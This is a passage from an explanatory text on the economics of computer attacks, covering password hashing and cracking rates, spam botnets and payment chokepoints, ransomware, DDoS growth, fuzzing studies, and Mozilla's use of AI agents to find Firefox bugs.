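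Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the password-security company Specops measured an RTX 5090 testing 219.5 billion passwords a second against MD5, but only 304,800 a second against bcrypt at cost factor 5, the low setting that benchmarks use. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a 2025 post on the forum of the widely used cracking program Hashcat, maxdha reported about 9,900 a second on one such card at cost factor 10. This is consistent with the 32-fold slowdown expected between the two settings. The table shows how long one card would take to try every possibility.

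| Random password | MD5 | bcrypt, cost 5 | bcrypt, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lowercase letters | about a thousandth of a second | 17 minutes | 9 hours |
| 8 lowercase letters | 1 second | 8 days | 8 months |
| 8 characters of any kind | 8 hours | 690 years | 21,000 years |
| 12 lowercase letters | 5 days | 9,900 years | 305,000 years |

The card makes 274 million times as many guesses a second against MD5 as the PDP-11/70 made against the first Unix hash, but only 12 times as many against bcrypt at cost 10. The gain per dollar is larger, since the PDP-11/70 was far more expensive, but this bcrypt setting still cancels most of five decades of hardware progress.

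Real passwords are much weaker than random ones. According to Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes*, the security company Kaspersky studied 231 million leaked passwords and found that, if a site had used MD5, an RTX 5090 could crack 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour, up from 59% within an hour in 2024. The guesses the card could make in one minute against MD5 would take 42 years against bcrypt at cost 10. Cheap computing therefore did give attackers who had obtained the password file a lasting advantage against sites that kept using fast hashes.

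The bcrypt setting has to rise as hardware improves. IBM's *The ‘Cracken’ in action* describes a cracking machine whose eight GTX 1080 cards, a 2016 model, together made 118,600 bcrypt guesses a second. A single RTX 5090, released in 2025, makes more than twice as many. That is about a 20-fold gain per card in nine years, so a site would have to raise the setting by one step roughly every two years to keep up, or somewhat less often if the gain is measured per dollar. The site's own servers also get faster, which keeps the delay at login tolerable. But a site doesn't know its users' passwords, so it generally has to wait for each user to log in before it can compute a stronger hash.

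The AI boom has helped password crackers less than one might expect. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that costs about $30,000, was slower than the gaming card in every test Specops ran, and little more than half as fast on MD5. Cracking relies on 32-bit integer arithmetic, but designers of AI chips devote most of the chip to other kinds of calculation.

Chips built for cracking are a greater danger. Bcrypt needs little memory, so a designer can put many copies of the circuit on one chip. Scrypt (2009) and Argon2 (2015) are memory-hard functions, so each guess ties up a large block of memory while it runs. Memory takes up space on any chip, so a special design gives an attacker much less advantage.

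Blocki and colleagues model the cost of one guess against a memory-hard function as

*k* = *τC* + *τ*²*M*

where *τ* is the number of steps, *C* is the cost of one step, and *M* is the cost of keeping one block of memory occupied for one step, which they put at 1/3,000 of *C*. The second term grows with the square of *τ* because a longer run also uses more memory. If a site doubles the login delay, a bcrypt guess costs the attacker twice as much, but a memory-hard guess costs nearly four times as much. At about a million steps, which take a server roughly a tenth of a second, the memory term makes each guess some 350 times as expensive.

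### When the next guess isn't worth making

How slow a hash needs to be depends on what the attacker expects to earn. In Blocki and colleagues' model, a rational attacker tries passwords in order of popularity and gives up on an account when the next guess costs more than the value of the account multiplied by the chance that the guess is right.

To estimate those chances, they used data on how often each password occurred among 70 million Yahoo users. The share of accounts that an attacker cracks after *t* guesses at each is approximately

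0.0211 × *t*^0.2166.

By this formula, doubling the share of accounts cracked takes about 25 times as many guesses. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget cracks about 4.5 times as many accounts. That gain is much smaller than it was against DES, where attackers gained the full thousandfold.

Even so, the attacker usually has no reason to stop. By the same formula, if an account is worth more than the cost of about 27 million guesses, each further guess is worth its cost until the attacker finds the password. Blocki and colleagues took the price of a guess from Bitcoin mining, which repeatedly computes the hash SHA-256. Miners' earnings in 2013 implied that a dollar bought about 140 trillion hashes. Stolen passwords sold for $4 to $30 in one survey and for about a dollar in a later study of Yahoo accounts. Blocki and colleagues also allowed for the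 fall in price when a thief sells many passwords at once, and the lowest value they considered was 28 cents.

When attackers breached the password manager LastPass in 2015, it was using a method called PBKDF2 to repeat SHA-256 100,000 times per guess. That was ten times the minimum that NIST recommended two years later. On these figures, it protected only accounts worth less than about two cents. For accounts worth $4, a memory-hard function could keep the share of passwords cracked below 20% without a long delay at login, while bcrypt or PBKDF2 would need more than 400 seconds per login to do the same. Blocki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which none of the developers asked to choose a password hash picked a memory-hard one.

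The prediction that attackers would crack every password is too strong. The formula implies that 55 million guesses would find them all, but a password of 12 random letters would take far more. Without assuming any formula, Blocki and colleagues still found that a rational attacker would crack at least 51% of the Yahoo passwords if an account was worth the cost of 700 million guesses, which is about 49 cents at LastPass's setting.

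The model probably also underestimates the protection bcrypt gives. It treats one bcrypt repetition as costing the same as one SHA-256 hash, because it assumes attackers would build their own chips. An RTX 5090 graphics card computes about 2,800 SHA-256 hashes in the time it takes to do one bcrypt repetition. SecurityBrief UK reports that machines with 8 to 16 of these cards sometimes rent for around $5 an hour. At that price, with eight cards, an attacker would never stop guessing if an account were worth more than about 12 cents at Dropbox, which used a bcrypt cost factor of 8 when thieves took 68.7 million hashes. At a cost factor of 12, the threshold would be about $2. The study's conclusion therefore holds for Dropbox, but at a cost factor of 12 it depends on what an account sells for.

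No practical password-hashing setting protects the most popular passwords. Suppose Yahoo had used bcrypt at cost 10 for the 500 million accounts whose hashes attackers stole in 2014. An attacker who spent one second on each account with one graphics card would crack about 15% of them, or 77 million, for roughly $87,000 in rent.

An attacker can also try the likeliest passwords first instead of making more guesses. Cracking programs, some of which use neural networks, learn from earlier leaks which passwords are likely. Blocki and colleagues' bounds suggest that the best programs of the time still had considerable room to improve, so better AI may help attackers more by improving their guesses than by speeding up their chips.

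### Ashley Madison and LastPass

In 2015 attackers stole nearly 40 million password hashes from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and published them a month later. The site used bcrypt with a cost factor of 12, but a programming error left some passwords protected only by MD5. Blocki and colleagues report that a group called CynoSure Prime cracked about 11 million of these in ten days.

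Against bcrypt at cost 12, an RTX 5090 makes only about 2,400 guesses a second, roughly 90 million times fewer than against MD5. The most common passwords can still be guessed within seconds at any setting, but a well-chosen password was out of reach. Some observers have called most of the passwords under bcrypt uncrackable, which is too strong. The comparison is unusually clean because both groups of passwords came from users of the same site.

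The theft from LastPass in 2022 turned out worse. The attackers took backups of about 30 million vaults. A vault holds a customer's other passwords and secrets, encrypted with a key that the software computes from one master password. A thief with a copy can therefore test guesses at the master password offline, as with a file of hashes. Some customers had stored the keys to their cryptocurrency in their vaults.

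Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach* reports that TRM Labs, which tracks cryptocurrency, linked the breach to thefts of $28 million from 2024 to early 2025 and $7 million in September 2025. TRM thought this was only a fraction of the total. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* reports that earlier findings from the wallet maker MetaMask suggest losses approaching $100 million.

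The evidence for offline guessing is indirect but fairly strong. The threat-intelligence firm Red Sky Alliance writes that the US Secret Service seized more than $23 million in 2025 and told a court that thieves had obtained the victims' keys by decrypting stolen vaults. Secret Service agents found no sign that phishing or malware had compromised the victims' devices.

The attackers could afford many more guesses than a thief of email accounts. A wallet holding $100,000 justifies 100,000 times as many guesses as an account that sells for a dollar, which offsets the protection that three or four extra random letters give a password. The attackers also had years to guess. An ordinary website that discovers a theft can make everyone choose a new password, but changing a LastPass master password did not affect the copy of the vault that the attackers already had. The customer had to change every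 password inside the vault and move the cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

LastPass also could not increase the computation needed to test each guess against vaults that the thieves already had. Better hardware probably helped the thieves little, because three years of progress at the rate the gaming cards improved would make guessing less than three times as fast. Running the same machines for three years instead of a week would allow more than 150 times as many guesses.

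*pCloud Says Hackers Accessed Encrypted Password Manager Data* (Arghire, 2026) describes a similar theft in late November 2026, in which attackers accessed email addresses and an encrypted copy of the data in pCloud Pass, another password manager. The company says that it never receives master passwords and that no available method can decrypt the data. *После взлома LastPass исчезали деньги с криптокошельков* (Antipov, 2026) points out that if the thieves kept copies, they can guess master passwords offline, where neither login limits nor a second factor will stop them. As of December 2, nobody had confirmed a successful decryption.

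### Taking the guessable secret away

A second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, stops an attacker who has guessed the password from logging in. It can't protect a stolen password vault, because the thief doesn't need to log in to open it. The vault's designer can solve this by combining the master password with a long random key stored only on the customer's devices, so that someone who steals the vault from the company has to guess both.

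Klein had already considered getting rid of passwords. He described smart cards that answer a challenge from the computer, so nobody can log in without the card. He thought they were very secure, but expensive and a nuisance to carry. Most people now carry a phone that can do the same job.

With passkeys, the user's device creates a separate pair of keys for each website, keeps the private key and sends the site the public one. At login, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it, usually after the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or a PIN. A thief who steals the site's credential file gets only public keys. Finding the private key for a public key on a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 operations, compared with at most 2^38 guesses for a password of eight lowercase letters.

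Most passkeys use the curve P-256, and Valsorda suspects that the discoveries announced in December 2026 have weakened it and other curves. If he is right, sites will have to replace these passkeys with post-quantum ones. Many sites also still accept the old password from people who lose their devices, so an attacker can keep guessing it.

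## Spam and flooding attacks: what free machines bought

Unlike a password cracker, who has to buy or rent graphics cards, a botnet operator pays for almost nothing, because the owners of the hijacked computers pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. In the cost formula, computing is therefore nearly free. Botnet operators could make far more attempts, and for a few of them there are good records of what the extra attempts earned.

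### Machines for a few cents each

Some botnet operators send email that tricks people into installing their program, and some release worms, which spread by themselves through unpatched software. Others log in to cameras, routers and television boxes that still have their factory passwords. Operators can also pay a specialist for each installation. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the spam business by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, put the going rate at about $200 per thousand computers in Western countries, or 20 cents each, and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia, or half a cent to one cent each.

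Storm, a large botnet of 2007 and 2008, recruited computers by emailing links to a supposed greeting card. If someone installed the card viewer, their computer joined the botnet. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how Storm used each new machine. The program first tested whether other computers could connect to the machine from outside. If they could, it became a proxy, which relayed messages for others. If not, it became a worker. Workers requested jobs through a proxy, and a few master servers sent back a list of email addresses and a template. The worker composed a slightly different message for each address, to get past filters, and reported which messages the mail servers had accepted.

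Many operators rent out their machines instead of using them. Around 2008, spammers paid a little under $80 per million messages. Websites called booters sell flooding attacks by subscription, so the customer needs no technical skill.

Spammers turned to botnets mainly because mail providers had begun sharing blacklists of the network addresses that sent spam. Of the hijacked PCs in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list. Those listed after receiving their orders were typically listed an hour and a half later. A hijacked PC therefore mostly supplied an address that nobody had blocked yet, which a faster processor could not do.

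Mining cryptocurrency is the one common use of a botnet that pays for computation directly. Bitcoin miners compete to find a hash with certain properties, and each earns roughly in proportion to the number of hashes it computes. At the 2013 rate that Blocki and colleagues used, about 140 trillion hashes to the dollar, a hijacked PC computing an assumed 10 million hashes a second would have needed 162 days to earn a dollar. A hundred thousand of them would have earned about $600 a day. Faster computers don't increase the total reward, because the Bitcoin software makes the task harder about every two weeks if miners have added capacity. Once specialized mining chips arrived, ordinary PCs earned almost nothing, and botnet operators moved to currencies such as Monero, whose designers chose a computation that suits ordinary processors.

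### 350 million messages, 28 orders

Until 2008, nobody outside the business had good figures on how many people buy from spam. Kanich and colleagues measured this by infiltrating the Storm botnet. They let its program infect eight virtual machines they controlled, which became proxies that relayed instructions to workers, the infected computers that sent the spam. Over the following weeks, 75,869 workers connected to these proxies. As instructions passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to copies of the spammers' websites.

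Storm therefore sent the same messages to the same people as it would have anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless page. The copied pharmacy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error when they tried to check out. The copied greeting-card site, which served both a general campaign and one for April Fools' Day, offered a program that only reported that someone had run it.

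| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fools' Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Mail servers accepted only a quarter of the messages, and filters caught most of those. In test accounts that the researchers had added to the mailing lists, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. One in 376 people who visited the pharmacy tried to buy something.

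The Storm botnet needed 50 to 70 times as many messages to find a customer as to infect another computer. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day, so its operators could get machines much more easily than they could make money from them. They were also running short of new people to write to, since nearly 40% of the pharmacy messages went to addresses already on the list.

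The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products. The eight proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet would have sold about $7,000 worth of drugs a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. The pharmacy probably kept half. An outsider paying the retail price for spam would have spent about $1,000 on messages to earn a $49 commission on one order. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the drug spam themselves and that, with the machines free, their main cost was paying two or three good programmers.

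These figures are rough. With so few orders, chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 19 to 40, and some buyers might not have completed payment. The researchers also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. But even if the sales estimate was ten times too low, Storm's drug sales would still have been under $100,000 a day, whereas an IBM specialist had suggested that its spam earned millions.

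Spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day by 2008, and filtering them had become an industry worth billions of dollars. Defenders as a group were spending far more than Storm earned, and by that measure the attackers had an advantage. But the advantage was weak, because adding more machines did little to turn it into income.

### The banks behind the pills

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the websites, and sorted those selling drugs, counterfeit watches and pirated software into 45 sales programs. They then attempted 120 purchases, and the card network approved 76.

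Many parties took part in a single spam order. A botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link in it used a domain name from a Russian registrar and led to a web server in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later a parcel arrived from Chennai, India.

Most of these parties were easy to replace. A new domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk, and sellers could host the shop with any of thousands of companies or on a hijacked PC. Banks were much scarcer, and three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised. One of the three, Azerigazbank in Baku, handled over 60%. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Sellers could not easily do without one, because most of their customers were in Western countries and paid by Visa or Mastercard.

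The card networks and the owners of the counterfeited brands soon tested this. In June 2011 Visa raised its fines and tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies. Savage (2013), who worked on all these studies, reports that Microsoft began complaining about individual merchant accounts that November. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programs over two years with 676 attempted purchases. An undercover purchase costing a few tens of dollars was enough to identify the seller's bank. After a complaint, the account usually disappeared within 30 days, and the seller could lose more than $1 million that the bank had held back to cover refunds.

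Most sellers who lost an account after a complaint found another bank: the researchers' next successful purchase went through a different one in 69% of cases, compared with 45% when an account disappeared without a complaint. The researchers could never buy from the seller again in 21% of cases after a complaint, barely more than the 18% without one. The figure was 38% for counterfeit software, but that is only six of sixteen accounts.

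The stronger evidence comes from the counterfeit software trade as a whole. Savage reports that 90% of the programs folded and that new ones shut down quickly. Complaints covered every program and continued when one moved to a new bank. Two programs survived by dropping the complaining company's products. Complaints against pharmacies were patchier, and the pharmacies had more money and experience.

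Many pharmacies began to disguise their sales. By 2012 nearly 70% of their card transactions carried a false label, such as groceries or cosmetics, up from about 10% in 2010. Some demanded scans of identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser reported that only about a tenth of orders were going through. Another wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Spammers could have bought another 100,000 hijacked computers for at most $20,000, but more computers would not have helped them open a bank account.

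### How ransomware got paid

Ransomware needed very little computing power and was possible long before it became a large business. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed floppy disks with a program that scrambled the names of a victim's files and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a virus could use public-key encryption to lock files so that only the attacker could restore them. An ordinary PC of the time could run such a program.

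Collecting the money was harder, because a criminal who asked for a card payment would have depended on the same banks as the spammers, and victims could have reversed the charge. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, let a victim pay a stranger abroad without a bank that could refuse or reverse the payment. The criminals behind CryptoLocker, a program that began to spread in 2013, accepted Bitcoin, and many imitators followed.

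Spammers could also take payment in Bitcoin, but they gained little from it. McCoy and colleagues saw sellers of counterfeit software try it without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a booter that lost access to PayPal, and found that customers who had paid through regulated methods like PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Someone who wants cheap pills can buy them elsewhere, but a hospital that can't open its patient records has a strong reason to learn quickly how to buy cryptocurrency.

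Ransom payments became much larger as gangs concentrated on organizations that could afford to pay millions. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is more than 200 times the annual sales that Storm's drug spam might have generated, although it covers a whole industry and Storm was a single botnet. The falling price of computing over the same period cannot explain the growth, because encrypting a victim's files had been affordable since the 1990s.

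Cryptocurrency made it easier for attackers to collect money, but it did not remove every obstacle. Bitcoin transactions are public, and gangs usually have to use an exchange to convert their bitcoin to ordinary money, which gives the police a company to approach. After the US company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in 2021, investigators recovered roughly half of it. Victims can also refuse to pay, and more of them did in 2024.

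### Floods a hundred times larger

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a target from many machines at once. The attacker doesn't have to sell anything to the victim's users or get past a filter, so extra machines should help more than they do with spam.

Floods have grown. The largest publicly known one in 2013, against the anti-spam group Spamhaus, reached about 0.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second (Tbps). *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) reported that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, had blocked a then-record flood of 7.3 Tbps in mid-May 2025. That summer, a botnet called Aisuru, which Cloudflare estimated controlled one to four million devices, reached 29.7 Tbps. The current record is a 31.4 Tbps flood in November 2025 that lasted 35 seconds (Security Affairs, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped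 by Cloudflare*). Cloudflare's reports for the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger one.

That is about a hundredfold increase in under 13 years. For most of that time, the cost of ordinary processors fell by only about 3% a year. The growth came from the number of connected devices and the speed of their connections. According to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025*, the botnet behind the record consisted mostly of infected Android TV devices. If one to four million devices took part, each had to send only 8 to 31 megabits per second, which many home connections support.

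An attacker can also enlarge a flood without adding machines. In an amplification attack, the botnet sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers reply to the victim, and with some protocols the replies are tens to hundreds of times larger than the requests.

Attacks above 1 Tbps were already routine in the third quarter of 2025, when Cloudflare counted an average of 14 very large attacks a day. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. Cloudflare (2026) reported 251 in the third quarter and suggested that police action might explain the fall. The authorities had dismantled four large botnets, including Aisuru, early in the year, but this can't fully explain the fall, since the number of attacks first rose sixfold. A 21-country operation against booters, which took down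 53 domains, fits the timing better because Cloudflare saw total attack traffic decline after a peak in April, although new botnets have already appeared.

Other counts disagree. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, partly because attackers had begun to use hijacked cloud servers. Cloudflare's third-quarter figures seemed to show the opposite, with three times as many attacks as a year earlier and 98% of them below one gigabit per second. Each company counts only the attacks it can see. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare counted 23.2 million, while the network-monitoring company Netscout counted 9.1 million, according to *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026).

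### Why a shared network can absorb them

If a thousand websites each buy a 0.01 Tbps connection, they have 10 Tbps in total, but a flood of 0.011 Tbps takes down any one of them. If they instead route their traffic through a shared network with the same total capacity, an attacker has to overwhelm most of the 10 Tbps to take down a single site. Sharing works because attackers rarely flood all the customers at once, just as an insurer can cover many houses because few burn in the same year.

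Cloudflare has 500 Tbps of capacity in more than 330 cities, so the record flood equaled about 6% of that capacity. Its network directs traffic to a nearby data center, which divides a worldwide flood into many smaller ones. Software discards the unwanted traffic before it reaches the customer.

Cloudflare has less margin than the 6% figure alone would indicate. Its capacity averages about 1.5 Tbps per city, so a botnet concentrated in one region could overload the data centers there long before it filled the whole network. Attacks could also catch up with the network's total capacity. The record attack size would reach 500 Tbps in about seven and a half years at its average growth rate since 2013, but in less than one year at the rate from May to November 2025. Cloudflare can add capacity in the meantime and spread the cost over all its customers, which a single website can't do.

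Sites outside such a network remain exposed. Cloudflare says that 0.0001 Tbps is enough to overwhelm a typical server or website and that 0.1 Tbps can knock most unprotected data centers offline. Anyone who can pay a booter may be able to launch the smaller attack. Cloudflare's basic protection is free, so many small sites are exposed because nobody has set it up, not because they can't afford it. Sites that call for help only once a flood begins aren't much better off, because most attacks are over quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% ended within ten minutes, although the disruption they cause can last for hours.

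Politically motivated attackers also avoid the payment limit, since they don't need their floods to make money. Within 72 hours of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, researchers recorded 149 claims of flooding attacks against 110 organizations in 16 countries. Nearly half of the targets were government bodies. These claims don't prove damage, and activist groups have reason to exaggerate.

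Pooling also exposes customers to the provider's own mistakes. Cloudflare protects more than a fifth of the web, so one of its mistakes can take down many sites at once. IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* describes an outage in November 2025 that engineers first investigated as a possible attack by Aisuru. They then found that the cause was a fault in Cloudflare's own systems.

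## Finding vulnerabilities: why more machines found few new ones

A flood can take down a server that has no faults, but breaking into software requires finding a vulnerability first. Karger and Schell found one of theirs partly with a test program that repeatedly attempted forbidden operations. Fuzzing applies a similar idea on a much larger scale, by running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Once set up, it runs day and night with little supervision, so it looked like the most direct way to use cheap computing to find vulnerabilities.

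### From line noise to guided search

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was using a Unix machine over a telephone line during a storm. The storm added stray characters to his commands, and these kept crashing ordinary programs. He had students reproduce the effect with a program that generated random characters. Miller, Fredriksen and So published the results in 1990 as *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Random characters crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version of Unix they tested.

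A crash matters to an attacker because it often means the program has read or written memory it should not have. With enough work, an attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the machine.

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. An image viewer rejects any file that lacks the right opening bytes, so the code after that check never runs. If a program requires a specific four-byte value, random input passes about once in 4.3 billion tries.

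Coverage-guided fuzzers, which became popular after Michal Zalewski released one called AFL in 2013, make much better use of each try. They record which branches of the program each input reaches, save any input that reaches a new branch, and make later inputs by randomly altering the saved ones, so they don't have to pass the same check by luck every time. In 2014 Zalewski started AFL on an image decoder with a text file containing only the word "hello". After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid JPEG image.

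Large companies then ran fuzzers on a large scale. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been running them on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. These fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. A bug is any programming error, and only some bugs are vulnerabilities.

### Twice the machines, about one more bug

Google fixes the bugs it finds, so the same machines find fewer new ones over time. Marcel Böhme, of Monash University in Australia, and Brandon Falk, of the security firm Gamozo Labs, asked how many more machines it would take to keep finding new bugs at the same rate.

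They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Google's LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, and on 25 more that each contained a known vulnerability. AFL ran for four days at a time on six programs, including the network analyzer Wireshark.

They simulated larger fleets by rescaling time. If one machine found a crash after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would have found it after one minute. This favors the larger fleet, because it assumes that every machine receives every useful input immediately and without overhead. In a small test without such sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers did little better than 32 unguided ones.

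With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs, and 512 machines would have done it in under a minute.

Finding additional bugs took far more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of bugs, so machines had to increase exponentially for bugs found to increase linearly. Extra machines helped even less on some programs. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

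A short calculation explains both results. Let *p* be the chance that one random input triggers a particular bug. The chance that *n* inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of these chances over all the bugs in the program:

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*]

Suppose the easiest bug has a *p* of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The table shows some of these bugs after 1,024 inputs and after 2,048.

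| Chance that one input triggers the bug | Found after 1,024 inputs | Found after 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 512 | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 2,048 | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 8,192 | 12% | 22% |
| **Expected total, all bugs** | **10.3** | **11.3** |

Doubling the inputs moves every percentage in the table down one row, which adds one bug to the total. A million inputs find about 20 bugs, and a billion find about 30. Most of the extra inputs trigger easy bugs that have already been found.

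The result depends on how widely the values of *p* are spread. If only one rare bug were left, or if all bugs were equally hard to find, doubling the machines would at first nearly double the chance of success. Böhme and Falk infer from their data that real bugs resemble the example, in that a few are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare. They call the pattern an empirical law, meaning that they observed it but did not prove it. The pattern isn't perfectly smooth, since on the library libxml2 coverage began to grow faster partway through and then settled into a second steady phase.

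The cost formula assumes that each attack takes a fixed number of operations. Fuzzing breaks that assumption in the defender's favor, because in the example each new bug takes as many inputs to find as all the earlier ones together. The 40-million-fold fall in the price of computing amounts to about 25 doublings of the inputs that the same money can test, so it would yield only about 25 more bugs in each program.

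### The advantage of searching first

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google fuzzes for a month on 25,000 machines and finds nothing new. It then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, 100 times as many, would find at most about five more critical bugs.

The paper's estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, has about a 15% chance or less of finding a critical bug looks too low. Going from 2.5 million to 250 million machines takes 6.6 doublings and yields five bugs, or about 0.75 of a bug per doubling. The attacker would therefore have a roughly even chance of finding one. The 15% seems to be the share of the five bugs that one doubling should yield.

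The comparison still strongly favors the defender. Assuming a machine costs $10 a month, Google's five bugs would cost $5 million each, and the attacker's next five would cost $500 million each. Hijacked machines would not make up the difference. Even the Aisuru botnet would only have roughly matched Google's hypothetical fleet, and only if every infected device could have run a fuzzer.

But an attacker can use a different fuzzer. Security researchers who commented on the study said that a better fuzzer would help far more than a bigger fleet. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a programming language, for example, can produce valid programs as test inputs, while random changes mostly produce nonsense. If that makes a bug a thousand times as likely to turn up on each try, it helps as much as doubling the fleet ten times. A skilled attacker with a few machines can therefore find bugs that a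 defender with many more has missed.

An attacker can also choose code that nobody has fuzzed, where the easy bugs remain. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, points out that fuzzing takes considerable labor to set up, because somebody has to write a small program, called a harness, that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of the software. As a result, fuzzers reach only a small part of the code in many important projects and mostly cannot reach network protocols. OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which code its fuzzers reach, and according to Chauvin, attackers concentrate on the rest.

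Fuzzers also miss errors that don't cause a crash. If a mail server shows one customer another customer's messages but keeps running, the fuzzer reports nothing. Tools such as AddressSanitizer help by stopping a program as soon as it misuses memory, so fuzzers can detect many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. These tools can't detect a missing permission check, because they have no information about who is allowed to read what.

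Finally, a crash is only a sign of a possible vulnerability. Thousands of crashing inputs may come from one bug, and somebody has to group them, work out the cause, judge how dangerous it is and write a fix. Cheaper computing produces more crashes without adding people to do this work.

### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to automate the whole job. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find errors in programs it had never processed before, build working attacks against its rivals' copies, and repair its own copies without breaking them or slowing them down.

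Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. Symbolic execution follows one path through the program, collects every condition the input has to meet, and solves for an input that meets them all. This turns the four-byte check, which a random input passes once in 4.3 billion tries, into a single equation.

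The number of paths in symbolic execution can also grow exponentially. Each branch can double it, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths. Mayhem used a fuzzer to explore programs quickly and symbolic execution to get past checks where random changes failed.

All seven teams had the same hardware, with more than a thousand processor cores each, so computing power can't explain who won. Better searching wasn't the only factor either, since Mayhem malfunctioned for much of the second half and still won because of its early lead.

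Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and came last. The challenge had also been easier than real work in one important respect, because its programs ran on a simplified operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the system), while Linux has several hundred. By 2016, the best available methods running on a thousand cores could find and exploit errors in small programs but could not replace a good human team.

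### What a reader finds

A language model can instead search by reading the code and working out which inputs would break it. A bug that Mozilla fixed in its Firefox browser in 2026 illustrates the difference. Firefox stored a number related to table rows in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535. It had a safeguard against larger numbers, but a setting that makes a cell span all remaining rows bypassed it. A page with that setting and more than 65,535 rows overflowed the number.

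Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. A random change is unlikely to produce the special setting, and even less likely to produce it in a table with tens of thousands of rows. Someone who reads the code and notices the 16-bit limit can write the test page in a few lines. Reading the code therefore raises *p* for this bug from almost zero to a substantial value.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers used AI models to look for errors in Firefox. Earlier models, such as GPT-4, reported too many errors that weren't there, and a false report takes much longer to disprove than to generate. Newer models can act as agents that test their own findings, which removes most of that problem. The agent identifies a possible error in a particular file, writes a test page to trigger it, runs the page in Firefox and drops the idea if it can't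 reproduce the failure. Mozilla built this system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment and ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file.

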